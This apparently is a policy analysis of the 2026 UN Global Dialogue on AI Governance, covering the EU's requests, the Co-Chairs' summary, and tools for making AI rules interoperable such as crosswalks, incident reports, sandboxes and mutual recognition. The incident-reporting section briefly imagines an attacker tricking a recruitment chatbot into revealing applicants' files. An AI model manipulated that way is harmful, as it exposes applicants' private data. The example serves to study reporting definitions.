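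The Panel counted over 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and found them largely voluntary and concentrated at the company level, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Chatham House gives no figure for how many are voluntary. It treats the count as a sign of fragmentation, which is true in the sense that the instruments vary. The count doesn't measure whether their rules conflict, which can happen even between two laws of the same type.

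The finding about companies matters more for the EU's case. If most AI governance consists of policies that companies write for themselves, aligning national laws or coordinating the OECD with the G7 would leave much of it unchanged. The finding supports the EU's May statement that trust in AI cannot rest on companies' self-assessments more than it supports the EU's April complaint about the international landscape.

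The Panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought they would politicise its evidence. It planned three shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, all due before its next annual report. The EU had suggested the first two subjects in June but not the third, although the third is the closest the Panel has come to the shared audit methods the EU wanted.

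### A speech without the word "fragmentation"

Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for communications networks, content and technology, spoke for the EU and its member states on 7 July. He delivered a shorter version of the full statement, which is in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

Viola began with frontier AI, the most advanced models, whose capabilities he said had been unimaginable "only a few months or even weeks ago". He described Europe's investment in supercomputers and computing capacity and an "AI-first approach" to industry. He then warned of AI that manipulates children and criminals who use AI to probe power grids for weaknesses. The written text also warns that generative AI threatens to replace the artists and journalists whose work it was built on.

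The EU's answer to these risks was its own "uniform risk-based AI rules". Viola did not name them, but he clearly meant the AI Act. He said that EU legislation intervenes only where the risk is too high or unacceptable. This description is incomplete, because the Act also covers transparency and general-purpose models. The EU had not mentioned the Act in April, but in July it offered its experience with these rules as a contribution to the global conversation and said it was ready to learn from others.

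The longest argument in the written text is about evidence. The EU complained that "the political debate on AI is currently outpacing the empirical one", and that governments were making decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. It wanted the Scientific Panel to supply a factual baseline, free of outside influence. Without one, the EU feared a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue technological advances regardless of the consequences. Viola's speech omitted the race to the bottom and most of the argument about evidence.

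Neither version mentions fragmentation, coherence, interoperability or compatibility, the EU's main themes in April and May. The change may mean little, since Viola had a few minutes, the programme was fixed, and the EU had already made the point at three consultations. Still, this was the EU's one statement to the full meeting, and anyone who heard only this speech would have thought the EU's priority was scientific evidence rather than coherence.

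Other speakers made the April argument instead, and most were talking about rules, not forums. On the first morning, Secretary-General Guterres warned of a "patchwork of incompatible rules" that raises costs and protects no one, according to the United Nations transcript. Thailand's minister called fragmentation the greatest risk to trust in AI. Rwanda's minister said that African entrepreneurs find it hard to grow across borders "when every market has a different rulebook", and pointed to a declaration on AI that 49 African countries had adopted in Kigali the year before. Zimbabwe proposed mutual recognition of AI ethics standards and an "interoperability by default pledge". Among EU members, the Dutch minister called interoperability the organising principle for the next phase of AI governance, and Ireland's minister said that everyone had a duty to address fragmentation.

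The EU's theme of interoperability won support in Geneva even though the EU's own speaker left it out, but some supporters attached conditions. Indonesia's minister wanted "interoperability, not uniformity" and summed up the country's position as "capacity before compliance". Pakistan's minister said that countries new to AI must help write the interoperability frameworks alongside the leaders. The EU had taken a step towards this in May by inviting contributions from outside the EU and OECD frameworks.

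### The Dialogue of Dialogues

The Co-Chairs called the last plenary the "Dialogue of Dialogues". It was meant to bring together the two days' discussions and consider how the many existing AI initiatives could reinforce one another, which is close to what the EU had asked for on 8 April.

Chatham House later described the Dialogue of Dialogues as a proposal from the meeting. In its account, the UN would link existing initiatives without becoming a regulator above states. Smaller coalitions of countries would work on shared problems, such as detecting deepfakes, and the results would serve as "translation keys" between different sets of rules. A developer could then use one set of tests to show that a product meets the rules of several countries. Chatham House conceded that the approach could not bind the United States or China and, if handled badly, might fragment governance further.

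According to the transcript, no one put a proposal to the meeting and it made no decisions. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said that the UN could be "a reference point and a gathering" for processes such as the G7, the G20 and the AI summits. Namibia's minister hoped for a shared but flexible reference framework by May 2027, which small states could use as a template for their own laws. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted the Dialogue to set a minimum standard for AI governance worldwide and to give affected communities a formal way to take part in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, objected to the calendar, saying that AI now changes every quarter and that governance on a yearly basis will not keep up. Co-Chair Egriselda López said in closing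 that the Dialogue's task was "not to replace these valuable efforts, but to connect them", though none of these speakers said who would do this between July and May 2027.

Earlier that afternoon, the 90-minute session on other AI governance initiatives had come closer to addressing duplication. The moderator asked one panellist how the Dialogue could strengthen cooperation "rather than creating additional fragmentation". The panellist suggested borrowing from twenty years of internet governance, with its open processes and grounding in human rights law, and attending the next Internet Governance Forum. The advice was sensible but included no example of two bodies doing the same work.

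Mariya Gabriel of UNESCO reported that a UN database listed 623 initiatives on AI capacity-building across 66 UN entities, and that only 87 of them, about 14%, involved more than one entity. These figures show where to look for duplication but don't prove it, since two agencies may have good reasons to run separate courses in different countries. In May, the EU had requested a review of duplicated effort. The database is the closest thing to a starting point for that review that anyone produced in Geneva, though it covers only the UN.

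### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their summary on 8 September. It runs to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), by Joris de Mooij. The Co-Chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
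2. Persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Everyone must consider human rights, and in particular the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of AI.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Cooperation is needed to advance interoperable approaches and "promote greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", and the UN offers a distinctive platform for that work.

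The fourth area closely resembles the EU's April language about coherence among existing international initiatives, but the Co-Chairs had already included this aim in their draft of 1 April, so it should not be credited to the EU. The summary's wording here is also weaker than the EU's, because the Co-Chairs describe the UN as a place to convene and do not give it, or anyone else, the job of making initiatives coherent.

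The summary is not binding, and "convergence" in it means only that two ambassadors heard many speakers make similar points. The summary's only formal use will be in the 2027 consultations on "common understandings".

Tammsaar had promised that the Co-Chairs' summary would reflect "both the convergence and the diversity of views". Participants disagreed about whether global rules should be binding. Strickland argued that only voluntary cooperation would work. Less than three hours later, Austria's state secretary told the final plenary that voluntary guidelines are not enough and called for a binding global framework. Bahrain announced exploratory work on a global AI treaty. The more than 1,500 written submissions also showed a split over priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

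Participants were also divided over human rights. In May the EU had proposed human rights law as the common base for national rules. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, and no reference to human rights in those of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars concluded that jurisdictions disagree about the need for a rights-based approach. That is probably true, but an omission from a bloc's statement is weak evidence of its members' views. India and Indonesia, both members of the Group of 77, endorsed human rights in their own speeches in Geneva, and Uruguay had spoken for the bloc in the spring.

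### The EU's seven requests

Measured against the programme, the speeches and the four areas of convergence, the EU's April requests fared as follows.

| Request of 8 April | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bring coherence to existing initiatives and avoid further fragmentation | Partly met | Two sessions and the fourth area of convergence took up the subject, but no one received the task |
| 2. More multistakeholder time, less plenary time | Partly met | Thematic discussions gained at least an hour and plenaries lost half an hour, but government speeches grew |
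| 3. End the duplicate sessions on interoperable approaches | Not met | Three sessions still shared a title |
| 4. Retitle the fourth cluster | Not met | The title stayed as it was |
| 5. Explain how heads of delegation would be assigned to sessions | Partly met | The UN published who could apply to speak and by when |
| 6. Address child safety and children's rights | Met | Guterres proposed a pledge, and the third area of convergence singles out children |
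| 7. Set up a mechanism to track agreed principles | Not met | There were no agreed principles and no mechanism |

The second result depends on which sessions count as multistakeholder. The sessions in which non-governmental participants could join the discussion, excluding the presentation of the Panel's report, totalled nine and a half hours in the draft programme and nine in the final one, or ten if the first thematic discussions did last three hours. The EU got more of the interactive format it preferred, but hardly any more time overall for companies, researchers and civil society.

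On the third request, the Co-Chairs renamed the sessions but did not remove the overlap. The final programme still had three, titled "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches", parts 1 to 3, with the third moved to the second day. Together they lasted four and a half hours, an hour longer than before. But the new title put the benefits of AI first, which may have eased the EU's worry that one cluster ranked above the others.

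The EU received only a partial answer to its fifth request, which concerned a practical detail. The United Nations invited governments to nominate heads of state, heads of government, ministers or others of similar rank as speakers by 28 May, but it is unclear how the organisers divided them between the plenary and the thematic sessions.

Child safety was the EU's clearest success, though again others contributed to it. Under Guterres's proposed pledge, companies should use child-specific tests with independent oversight to prove that any system a child can reach is safe, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and make sure it connects a child in distress to a human. Speakers from Indonesia, Iraq and Romania also called for protecting children. But child safety is easy to agree on, and the pledge is voluntary.

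The seventh request failed because there was nothing to track, a problem already visible in April. Ireland's minister asked again for "practical outcomes and follow-up", and Tammsaar relayed a challenge to governments to come to New York in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". If they do, someone could check on those commitments in later years.

### Talk and obligations

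Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argued that another place to discuss the harms of AI adds little because researchers and affected communities have documented them for years. The UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and speakers at the meeting seldom said which companies or governments were responsible for a harm. Aneja and Gupta wanted the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from well-established harms, and to set mandatory disclosure rules and enforceable red lines for those harms. Civil society groups asked for similar measures in the summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four areas of convergence contain no such bans.

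This describes the Dialogue accurately, but the Co-Chairs could not have imposed binding rules. The suggestion to separate settled questions from open ones is more useful because the 2027 Co-Chairs could apply it to their "common understandings" without new powers.

The Center on International Cooperation argues that only the UN combines universal membership with political legitimacy and brings all countries together on formally equal terms. At a Brookings meeting on the summer's summits on 23 July, some experts saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, though others found the discussion abstract. The first view has some merit. Rwanda, which complained about rulebooks, and Zimbabwe, which proposed mutual recognition, have no seat at the G7 or the OECD, and their statements gave the EU's argument for compatible rules support that the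 EU could not have provided itself. But the Center also admits that universal membership makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator".

EJIL: Talk! values the Dialogue as a place where different regulatory approaches can be compared, contested and, where appropriate, made interoperable, but doubts that principles of governance will produce a common understanding. It identifies universal access to AI technology, together with each country's ability to set conditions on that access, as the theme that could deliver commitments. This would suit the Group of 77 and China better than the EU, which had offered no money for capacity-building in the spring.

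## How different AI rules can be made to work together

On the morning of 7 July, the Geneva meeting spent nearly three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a cluster of topics that included interoperability. The facilitator, from the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO, compared AI rules to electrical sockets. Countries have different plugs and voltages, but travellers can charge their laptops because engineers have built adapters. The comparison works when governments want the same result, as they do with charging a laptop. But they sometimes write different AI rules because they want different results, and an adapter cannot remove that disagreement.

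Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired the session, said the world had enough AI principles and needed a common way to prove that people were applying them. According to the United Nations transcript, she proposed "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Dialogue, countries would work on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, interoperable incident reporting and ways of testing AI in many languages. They would also start preparing for mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates, with no deadline. Each country could phase in the changes as its institutions allowed.

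Chatham House supported the idea and called the five measures technical and "not overtly political", so governments could work on them even while relations between the great powers worsened. That description fits documentation and language testing well, but risk classes less so.

The timetable is also tight. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report by the Montreal research centre CEIMIA, includes a roadmap for governments that gives the first 18 months to definitions and early standards and leaves cross-border integration to months 36 to 60. Costa Rica's proposal allowed ten months. The roadmap doesn't measure how long such work takes, but it suggests that a glossary and a few pilot comparisons are about as much as anyone could finish by May 2027. Bogantes Zamora did not say who would do the work.

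Her list covers several of the tools that could deliver what the EU asked for. The table runs from the lightest to the strongest.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Each country's definitions | A common glossary |
| Comparable risk classes | Each country's criteria for risky uses | A guide to how each country would class a given product |
| Crosswalk | The individual requirements of two frameworks | A list of matches, partial matches and gaps |
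| Common documentation | The facts that several regulators want | One file that a company can reuse |
| Compatible incident reports | Accounts of harm in an agreed format | Records that regulators can combine and search |
| Linked regulatory sandboxes | A product on trial under regulators from several countries | Test evidence that all of them have seen |
| Common technical standards | Agreement among standards bodies | A method that laws can cite |
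| Mutual recognition | Confidence in another country's testers | Acceptance of a foreign test or certificate |

### Shared terms and risk classes

A glossary takes little effort to write, but people can agree on a word and still disagree about what it requires. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026), a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, gives the example of NATO. Its members have committed to the same six principles for their AI, including explainability and bias mitigation, which gives them a common basis for designing systems. Yet words such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definition, and their meaning varies with a country's law and culture.

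The report describes an approach in which developers would disclose how they designed a system and how it works in use, and each institution would judge those facts by its own principles. Two countries could then share the evidence without first agreeing on what "fair" means. But every institution would need staff who can make that judgment.

Risk classes are harder to compare. The science and technology adviser to the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) told the session that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk". The EU's AI Act classifies systems largely by their use, the United States relies on voluntary and sector-specific rules, and some other countries require companies to register algorithms or label content.

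ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance uses another method. The guide is not legally binding, according to Tomofuji (2026) in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World*, a law firm's newsletter. According to the newsletter's Japanese edition, the guide grades risk as low, medium or high by how likely and how serious the harm would be, but it bans no uses and has no list of high-risk systems.

Hiring software shows why risk ratings are hard to match across different rules. The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Under the ASEAN guide, a company might rate the same software as medium risk because it thinks discrimination is unlikely, while a competitor might rate a similar product as high. A table can't convert these ratings into EU categories, because the EU category is set by law and the ASEAN rating is a company's own estimate. Technical experts could get both companies to record the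 software's purpose and possible harms in the same way, but whether hiring software deserves extra legal duties would still be a political decision.

A comparison can also reveal gaps in supervision. The UAE adviser said a country may supervise AI in banking closely because it already has a banking regulator, but not supervise other risky uses in the same way because no authority is responsible for them. The adviser thought this problem was easier to fix than the international one. In June the UAE had merged the work of its AI office, its data office and the digital government arm of its telecoms regulator.

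### Crosswalks

A crosswalk matches each requirement of one framework with its nearest equivalent in another. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said Japan is working with ASEAN countries, particularly Singapore, on a crosswalk between the G7's Hiroshima Process and ASEAN's framework. He said the two sides had found some gaps but many more points in common, and that social or cultural differences explained most of the gaps.

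Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Singapore's media regulator lead the project together through ASEAN's working group on AI governance, according to ministry documents. The project compares the Hiroshima code of conduct with ASEAN's expanded guide on generative AI, according to a related ASEAN-Japan text. Iida suggested that other regions could copy the method. They probably could, but these two documents were an easy pair to start with. Both are voluntary, so a company that follows only one of them where they differ breaks no law.

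The overlap is smaller between a voluntary framework and a binding one. In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire with which companies report publicly on how they follow the Hiroshima code. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared it with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions concerned matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, showed strong or partial alignment. A company that has prepared its EU paperwork can reuse much of it for a Hiroshima report, but the figures do not show that a Hiroshima report would get a company far towards complying with EU law.

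Ten frameworks make 45 possible pairs, so someone also has to decide which are worth comparing. *Decoding AI Governance*, a paper that the non-profit Partnership on AI wrote with Microsoft, offers a way to choose. Partnership on AI's representative, Rebecca Finlay, co-chaired the Geneva session with Bogantes Zamora. The paper sorts governance instruments into a "stack", from broad declarations at the top to detailed technical standards at the bottom, and maps them by subject. It then identifies "anchors", which provide the foundation for other efforts, and "hooks", which build on an anchor and extend it to another level or subject. The Hiroshima questionnaire is an anchor for risk management work, and it becomes a hook when someone connects it to the AI Act's transparency duties.

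Researchers from Brookings and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, joined a discussion of this framework in April. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, report that the stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. Participants asked the designers to keep the tools up to date, since the landscape can change within a week. They also warned against "anchor inflation", in which so many texts count as foundations that the label is no longer useful. The framework can show that two instruments are connected, but a crosswalk is needed to show whether complying with one satisfies the other.

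Another way to cut down the work is to match every framework with one central catalogue, so that ten frameworks need only ten crosswalks. For example, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) matches the AI Act element by element with a catalogue of security and privacy controls. However, two rules that overlap with the same catalogue entry may not overlap with each other. An EU rule on system logs and another country's rule on keeping contracts could both overlap with an entry on "record-keeping" and so look related, although a company could obey one perfectly and ignore the other.

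### The transparency requirement, control by control

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, the Indian IT company, described this kind of mistake from experience. His company had tried to build an AI model to match regulations with each other, and found it harder than expected. The model could produce a rough first draft, but the same word stood for different duties in different texts. Ahmed said that transparency, for example, means explainable models in the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but evidence such as logs in the AI Act.

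Ahmed was right about the problem, but both sides of his example need correcting. He seems to have meant ISO/IEC 22989, a standard that defines AI terms, although the transcript gives a slightly different number. It treats transparency and explainability as separate properties. A system is transparent if the relevant people can get appropriate information about it, such as its limitations and data sources. It is explainable if it can express the important factors behind a result in a way humans understand.

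The AI Act deals with logs mainly in Article 12, on record-keeping. Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the business using it can interpret the output, and to supply instructions. Where relevant, the instructions must cover how to collect and read the logs described in Article 12. Article 86 provides a right to an explanation.

A small crosswalk between sets of AI rules needs a second ISO document alongside the glossary, because a glossary contains no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and companies can be certified to it.

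| Control | AI Act, for high-risk systems | ISO | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the business using the system what it can and cannot do | Article 13 lists what the instructions must contain, such as the level of accuracy and known risks | 42001 has the company work out what information users need and provide it | Partial |
| Record what the system does | Article 12 requires automatic logs, which companies must normally keep for at least six months | 42001 calls for logs at least while the system is in use, with no fixed period for keeping them | Partial |
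| Let the business interpret the output | Article 13 makes this a design requirement | 22989 defines explainability but requires nothing | Same idea, no matching duty |
| Explain a decision to the person it affects | Article 86 gives people this right for certain decisions | No equivalent right | None |

A crosswalk with a single row for "transparency" would have shown a match. But a company with a 42001 certificate can delete the logs of its hiring software after 30 days without violating the standard, and this will break the EU's high-risk rules once they apply in December 2027. Keeping the logs for a year would fix only the log-retention problem. The logs may show which version of the software rejected an applicant, and when, without showing why. The certificate is also limited evidence of compliance, because 42001 lets a company leave out a control if it can justify doing so, and the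 certificate covers how the company is run, not whether a particular product meets a legal requirement.

Ahmed wanted the participants to pay for a shared model of the lowest-level controls, which anyone could use to build more reliable crosswalks. In her closing summary, Bogantes Zamora listed detailed mapping between legal requirements, technical controls and evidence as essential. But crosswalks go out of date whenever either of the texts they link changes, so someone would have to maintain the model as well as build it.

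### Common paperwork and incident reports

Once a crosswalk shows which facts several regulators want, companies can collect them in one file. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the AI Act (2025) describes documentation as key to showing that a system complies, so a common format could save substantial work. It would not help where the facts are missing, however, and a 2025 roundtable in Athens concluded that AI systems already in use are inadequately documented (The Future Society, 2026).

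Confidentiality is another obstacle. Hiroshima reports are public, while the technical file for the AI Act is for regulators and may contain trade secrets. A company can use the same evidence for both but would have to write two versions.

The UAE adviser complained that no law requires anyone to report AI failures, and that regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way to learn of a failure before it happens again. The first claim is too broad, because the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents since August 2025. But those reports go to European authorities, and nothing ensures that a regulator in Nairobi or Abu Dhabi hears about them.

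Sharing incident reports requires agreement on what to count, but the Athens roundtable found definitions of an "AI incident" inconsistent and unclear. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a paper on reporting in the United States, covers threats to safety and rights but leaves out security incidents, in which outsiders compromise a system. Suppose an attacker tricks a recruitment chatbot into revealing applicants' files. A country that followed the paper's scope might not record the attack, while one with a broader definition would. If the two countries' totals were compared, the second country's AI would look more dangerous because its reporting was more thorough.

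Speakers in Geneva wanted to widen the definition in different ways. Latvia asked for minimum compatibility that would include tampering with training data. While preparing an open European language model, Latvian developers had filtered out millions of articles from a disinformation network, but they had no channel for warning others. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias in AI, wanted reports to record who was harmed as well as which model was involved, so that the system could later help people obtain a remedy. Both are good reasons to add fields to the form, but each extra field makes a busy company or small regulator less likely to complete it. A form with a few required fields and optional additions would be easier for many countries to adopt.

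Even a perfect form is useful only if someone notices the incident. The Athens roundtable also found that people detect incidents too late and that some of the planned capacity to respond does not exist in practice.

### Linked sandboxes and the Valencia lab

A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, proposed connecting sandboxes in different countries so that regulators could run joint pilots and share the evidence. For example, a Kenyan and a European regulator could supervise the same trial of hiring software, each with local applicants, and see whether the software treats the two groups equally well. The regulators would learn what each other looks for in a test without having to change their laws.

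Gill's proposal drew on the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, which his office opened in Valencia on 28 May with Spain's support. According to the United Nations' *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026), the lab compares AI policies, builds networks and develops prototype tools for cooperation. It began with four expert workshops on interoperability and on how companies apply governance frameworks, and promised governments a white paper with policy options in time for the Geneva meeting. Chatham House reports that the lab's proposals include shared incident reporting and crisis protocols. The lab has no authority over regulators. According to the press release, its papers reflect the experts' views and not necessarily the UN's, and Gill called his ideas practical guideposts, not recommendations.

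Regulators have little experience with linked sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative (2025) mapped 66 AI sandboxes worldwide but described cross-border collaboration as still at an early stage. Digital Watch's *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries* counts 25 national sandboxes in Africa, most of them for finance. Speakers at that session warned of high costs for regulators and companies, with the greatest burden on small firms. Linking two sandboxes adds coordination costs, and a product that does well in a joint trial still needs permission in each market.

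According to Tanner and colleagues, Singapore's AI sandbox matches companies with independent testers for specific concerns, such as discrimination in hiring. So many companies took part that Singapore added a programme to accredit the testers. Other countries could use that accreditation when deciding whose test results to trust.

### Common technical standards

Standards turn a broad duty into specific requirements that engineers can build to and auditors can check. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which develops AI standards jointly with ISO, told the session that standards translate the principles of international law into practical tools, give governments a basis for regulation and give industry a common language. Standards start out voluntary, but a government can make one compulsory by citing it in a law, as Chin and colleagues note. If several countries cite the same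 standard, a company can build and test to one specification for all of them.

*Position* (2026) argues for these reasons that AI governance needs technical protocols like ISO's as well as laws. It also warns that standards can entrench large companies and exclude small firms and the Global South unless the process is open and compliance is cheap. Participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues shared this worry. They found ISO's procedures hard for civil society and small organisations to follow, and feared that the AI Act's standards could become a global benchmark that people outside the EU had little chance to influence.

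Industry can also settle on a standard faster than committees can. An executive of the AI governance company Credo AI said the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI systems to other software, took about 18 months to go from an announcement to the standard that nearly everyone uses. But its designers had not worked out how to check whether an AI system has permission to act, and had to add this later. Rapid adoption of a protocol can therefore solve fragmentation before the governance questions are settled.

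If a shared test is flawed, every country that adopts it inherits the flaw. Buolamwini said that in some respected benchmarks less than 5% of the data represented the majority of the world's population, so progress on them was partly an illusion. A Scientific Panel member from the Australian science agency CSIRO described one remedy tried by the international network of AI safety institutes, in which each country tested models in different languages by a common method and they compared the results. The panel member cautioned that benchmarks alone are not enough for AI agents, whose tools and access to data can change while they work. Regulators would also need evidence from real use.

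CEIMIA looked for lessons in industries that have faced similar problems. The centre worked on its report from November 2024 to November 2025, with money from Google's charitable arm, and made case studies of four efforts outside AI. CEIMIA's *Policy Brief* summarises them:

- **Nanomaterials.** European laboratories measured these materials in different ways and had no standard definition. A project called NanoDefine produced tested methods and a software tool, so that regulators and manufacturers could classify them alike.
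- **Environmental data.** The EU's INSPIRE Directive required member states to put their maps and environmental data into common formats, in phases and with help for poorer states. Access across borders improved, but the technical rules were rigid and countries applied them unevenly.
- **Telecommunications.** Countries agreed on common telegraph rules in 1865. Cable-cutting in the First World War, and much later Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance, showed that networks also need continuous verification.
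- **The internet.** Its open protocols spread partly because the US government bought equipment that used them. National controls on content and data have since begun to split the network again.

CEIMIA concludes that governments should define and measure things early, keep rules adaptable, verify compliance and have technical and legal experts work together. The advice is sensible, though four chosen cases cannot show how often it works. Two of them relied on powers that the Dialogue lacks, since the EU could legislate for INSPIRE and the US government could fund the internet's protocols. NanoDefine is the most encouraging precedent for a voluntary effort on definitions, but it dealt with particle size, which a laboratory can measure. No comparable instrument can determine how much risk a society should accept from hiring software.

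### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a foreign test report or certificate as if it came from a domestic laboratory. The two countries must first agree on which requirements their tests cover. Each then checks that the other's laboratories are competent and independent, and both need a way to withdraw recognition from a laboratory that does poor work. Most of the lighter tools help prepare for mutual recognition, which may be why Costa Rica treated it as a later goal. Camelli and de Mooij had already listed a "Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism" among the outcomes they wanted from the first two Dialogues.

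Article 39 of the AI Act allows the EU to authorise testing bodies from a country with which it has such an agreement, provided they meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent level. An agreement would change little for hiring software, because providers may check their own compliance and there is no outside certificate to recognise. The EU's call in May for shared audit methods would have more effect if its own law required more audits.

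The United Nations University report includes ethical self-certification among its 20 recommendations. A company can easily produce such a statement and send it abroad, but foreign regulators have little reason to trust it.

Mutual recognition can also be one-sided in practice. Pakistan's delegate said that a country cannot trust what it cannot assess, and that the ability to test AI remains concentrated where companies build it. If Pakistan and the EU recognised each other's laboratories now, European laboratories would issue nearly all the certificates. Pakistan's companies might save some money, but its regulators would be accepting Europe's results without checking them. Testing centres shared by several countries would partly solve this, and the delegate asked for shared tools and pooled expertise.

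### What an adapter cannot fix

One participant in the April discussion proposed using "interoperability" only for technical systems and the meaning of the data they exchange, and "compatibility" for organisations and laws, where different rules can coexist. Tanner and colleagues report the concern that people who confuse the two may present a disputed policy as a technical necessity, or treat a technical limit as settled policy. The proposed definition of "interoperability" is narrower than the usual one at the UN, but the warning is useful for deciding what to hand to experts.

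| Difference between countries | What technical work can do | What governments must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Format of system logs | Agree on one format | How long companies must keep logs, and when privacy requires deletion |
| Bias tests | Agree on a method and compare results | How much unequal treatment is unlawful |
| Incident reports | Convert one form into another | Who must report, and which foreign authorities may see the report |
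| Registration of algorithms | Reuse the same technical file | Whether the state may delay or block a release |
| Prohibited uses | Describe each use in the same terms | Whether to prohibit it |

Participants in that discussion thought that most divergence concerned language and infrastructure, not underlying goals. *Position* similarly describes the regimes of China, the EU and the United States as sharing objectives but carrying them out in incompatible ways. The claim of shared goals is easier to accept for logs than for registration. China requires filings and security assessments for systems that can influence public opinion, while the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A common file format would make it cheaper for a company to deal with the Chinese authorities, but the two countries would still disagree about whether a government should have a say before a chatbot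 reaches the public.

In the transcript of the 7 July session, the Chinese view comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and no Chinese official speaks. Concordia's speaker called for a shared global architecture and standards for AI agents, and said that China was preparing binding standards. According to an outline from the Internet Governance Forum, China's international aims include joint mechanisms for testing, evaluating and regulating AI. China therefore seems open to the technical tools, at least in principle.

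Chin and colleagues come closest to testing how far such cooperation could go. Working with researchers from each country, they compared rules in China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom for self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data, under seven headings that ranged from official objectives to technical standards. Their report treats legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. It goes further in at least one area, recommending more harmonised rules on liability for self-driving vehicles, which would mean agreeing on who pays after a crash. It also recommends keeping the UN as the main forum for AI ethics. UNU Macau acknowledges in its *New Policy Report on Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* that the study was paid for by SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that would have to follow such rules. The funding is worth knowing about,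 though it is no reason to dismiss the study.

The EU's position in the session was less clear. The only speaker from an EU institution was Leonardo Cervera Navas of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions. He praised civil aviation because the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York, and wanted basic safety and ethical rules for AI to apply worldwide. That sounds closer to harmonisation than the EU's statement in May, which accepted that countries would make different choices. France, speaking for itself, wanted to avoid fragmentation by promoting common practices and pointed to the 56 companies that had signed up to the Hiroshima principles.

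Aviation is also an easier case than AI. Governments agree on what a plane crash is and that it should be prevented, but they agree less about which uses of AI are harmful. Brazil's delegate said that interoperability must not restrict a state's right to adopt its own rules, and Ethiopia's said that it did not require a single global law. But Bangladesh wanted binding legal obligations, and an academic from Mexico called for minimum standards that would bind every country. The UAE adviser suggested choosing a few components that matter to most countries and making those compatible. Incident reports and system logs would be good candidates, because regulators can exchange them without first agreeing on what to ban.

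## Competing forums and preparations for the 2027 Dialogue

Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create another international body for AI. By December, governments had also enlarged a US-led technology partnership, and three new declarations on AI safety had appeared, none of them through the Dialogue. The EU had worried in April about such growth in forums. But two of the declarations included nearly the same requests as the UN Secretary-General made, chiefly for independent testing of frontier models and shared reports of serious incidents.

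### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and its founding members signed the agreement establishing it on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". That aim would not in itself oblige any member to change its AI laws. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South.

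The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan signed. No EU country did, and the European Commission said the EU had received no formal invitation to join as of 23 October (EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026)).

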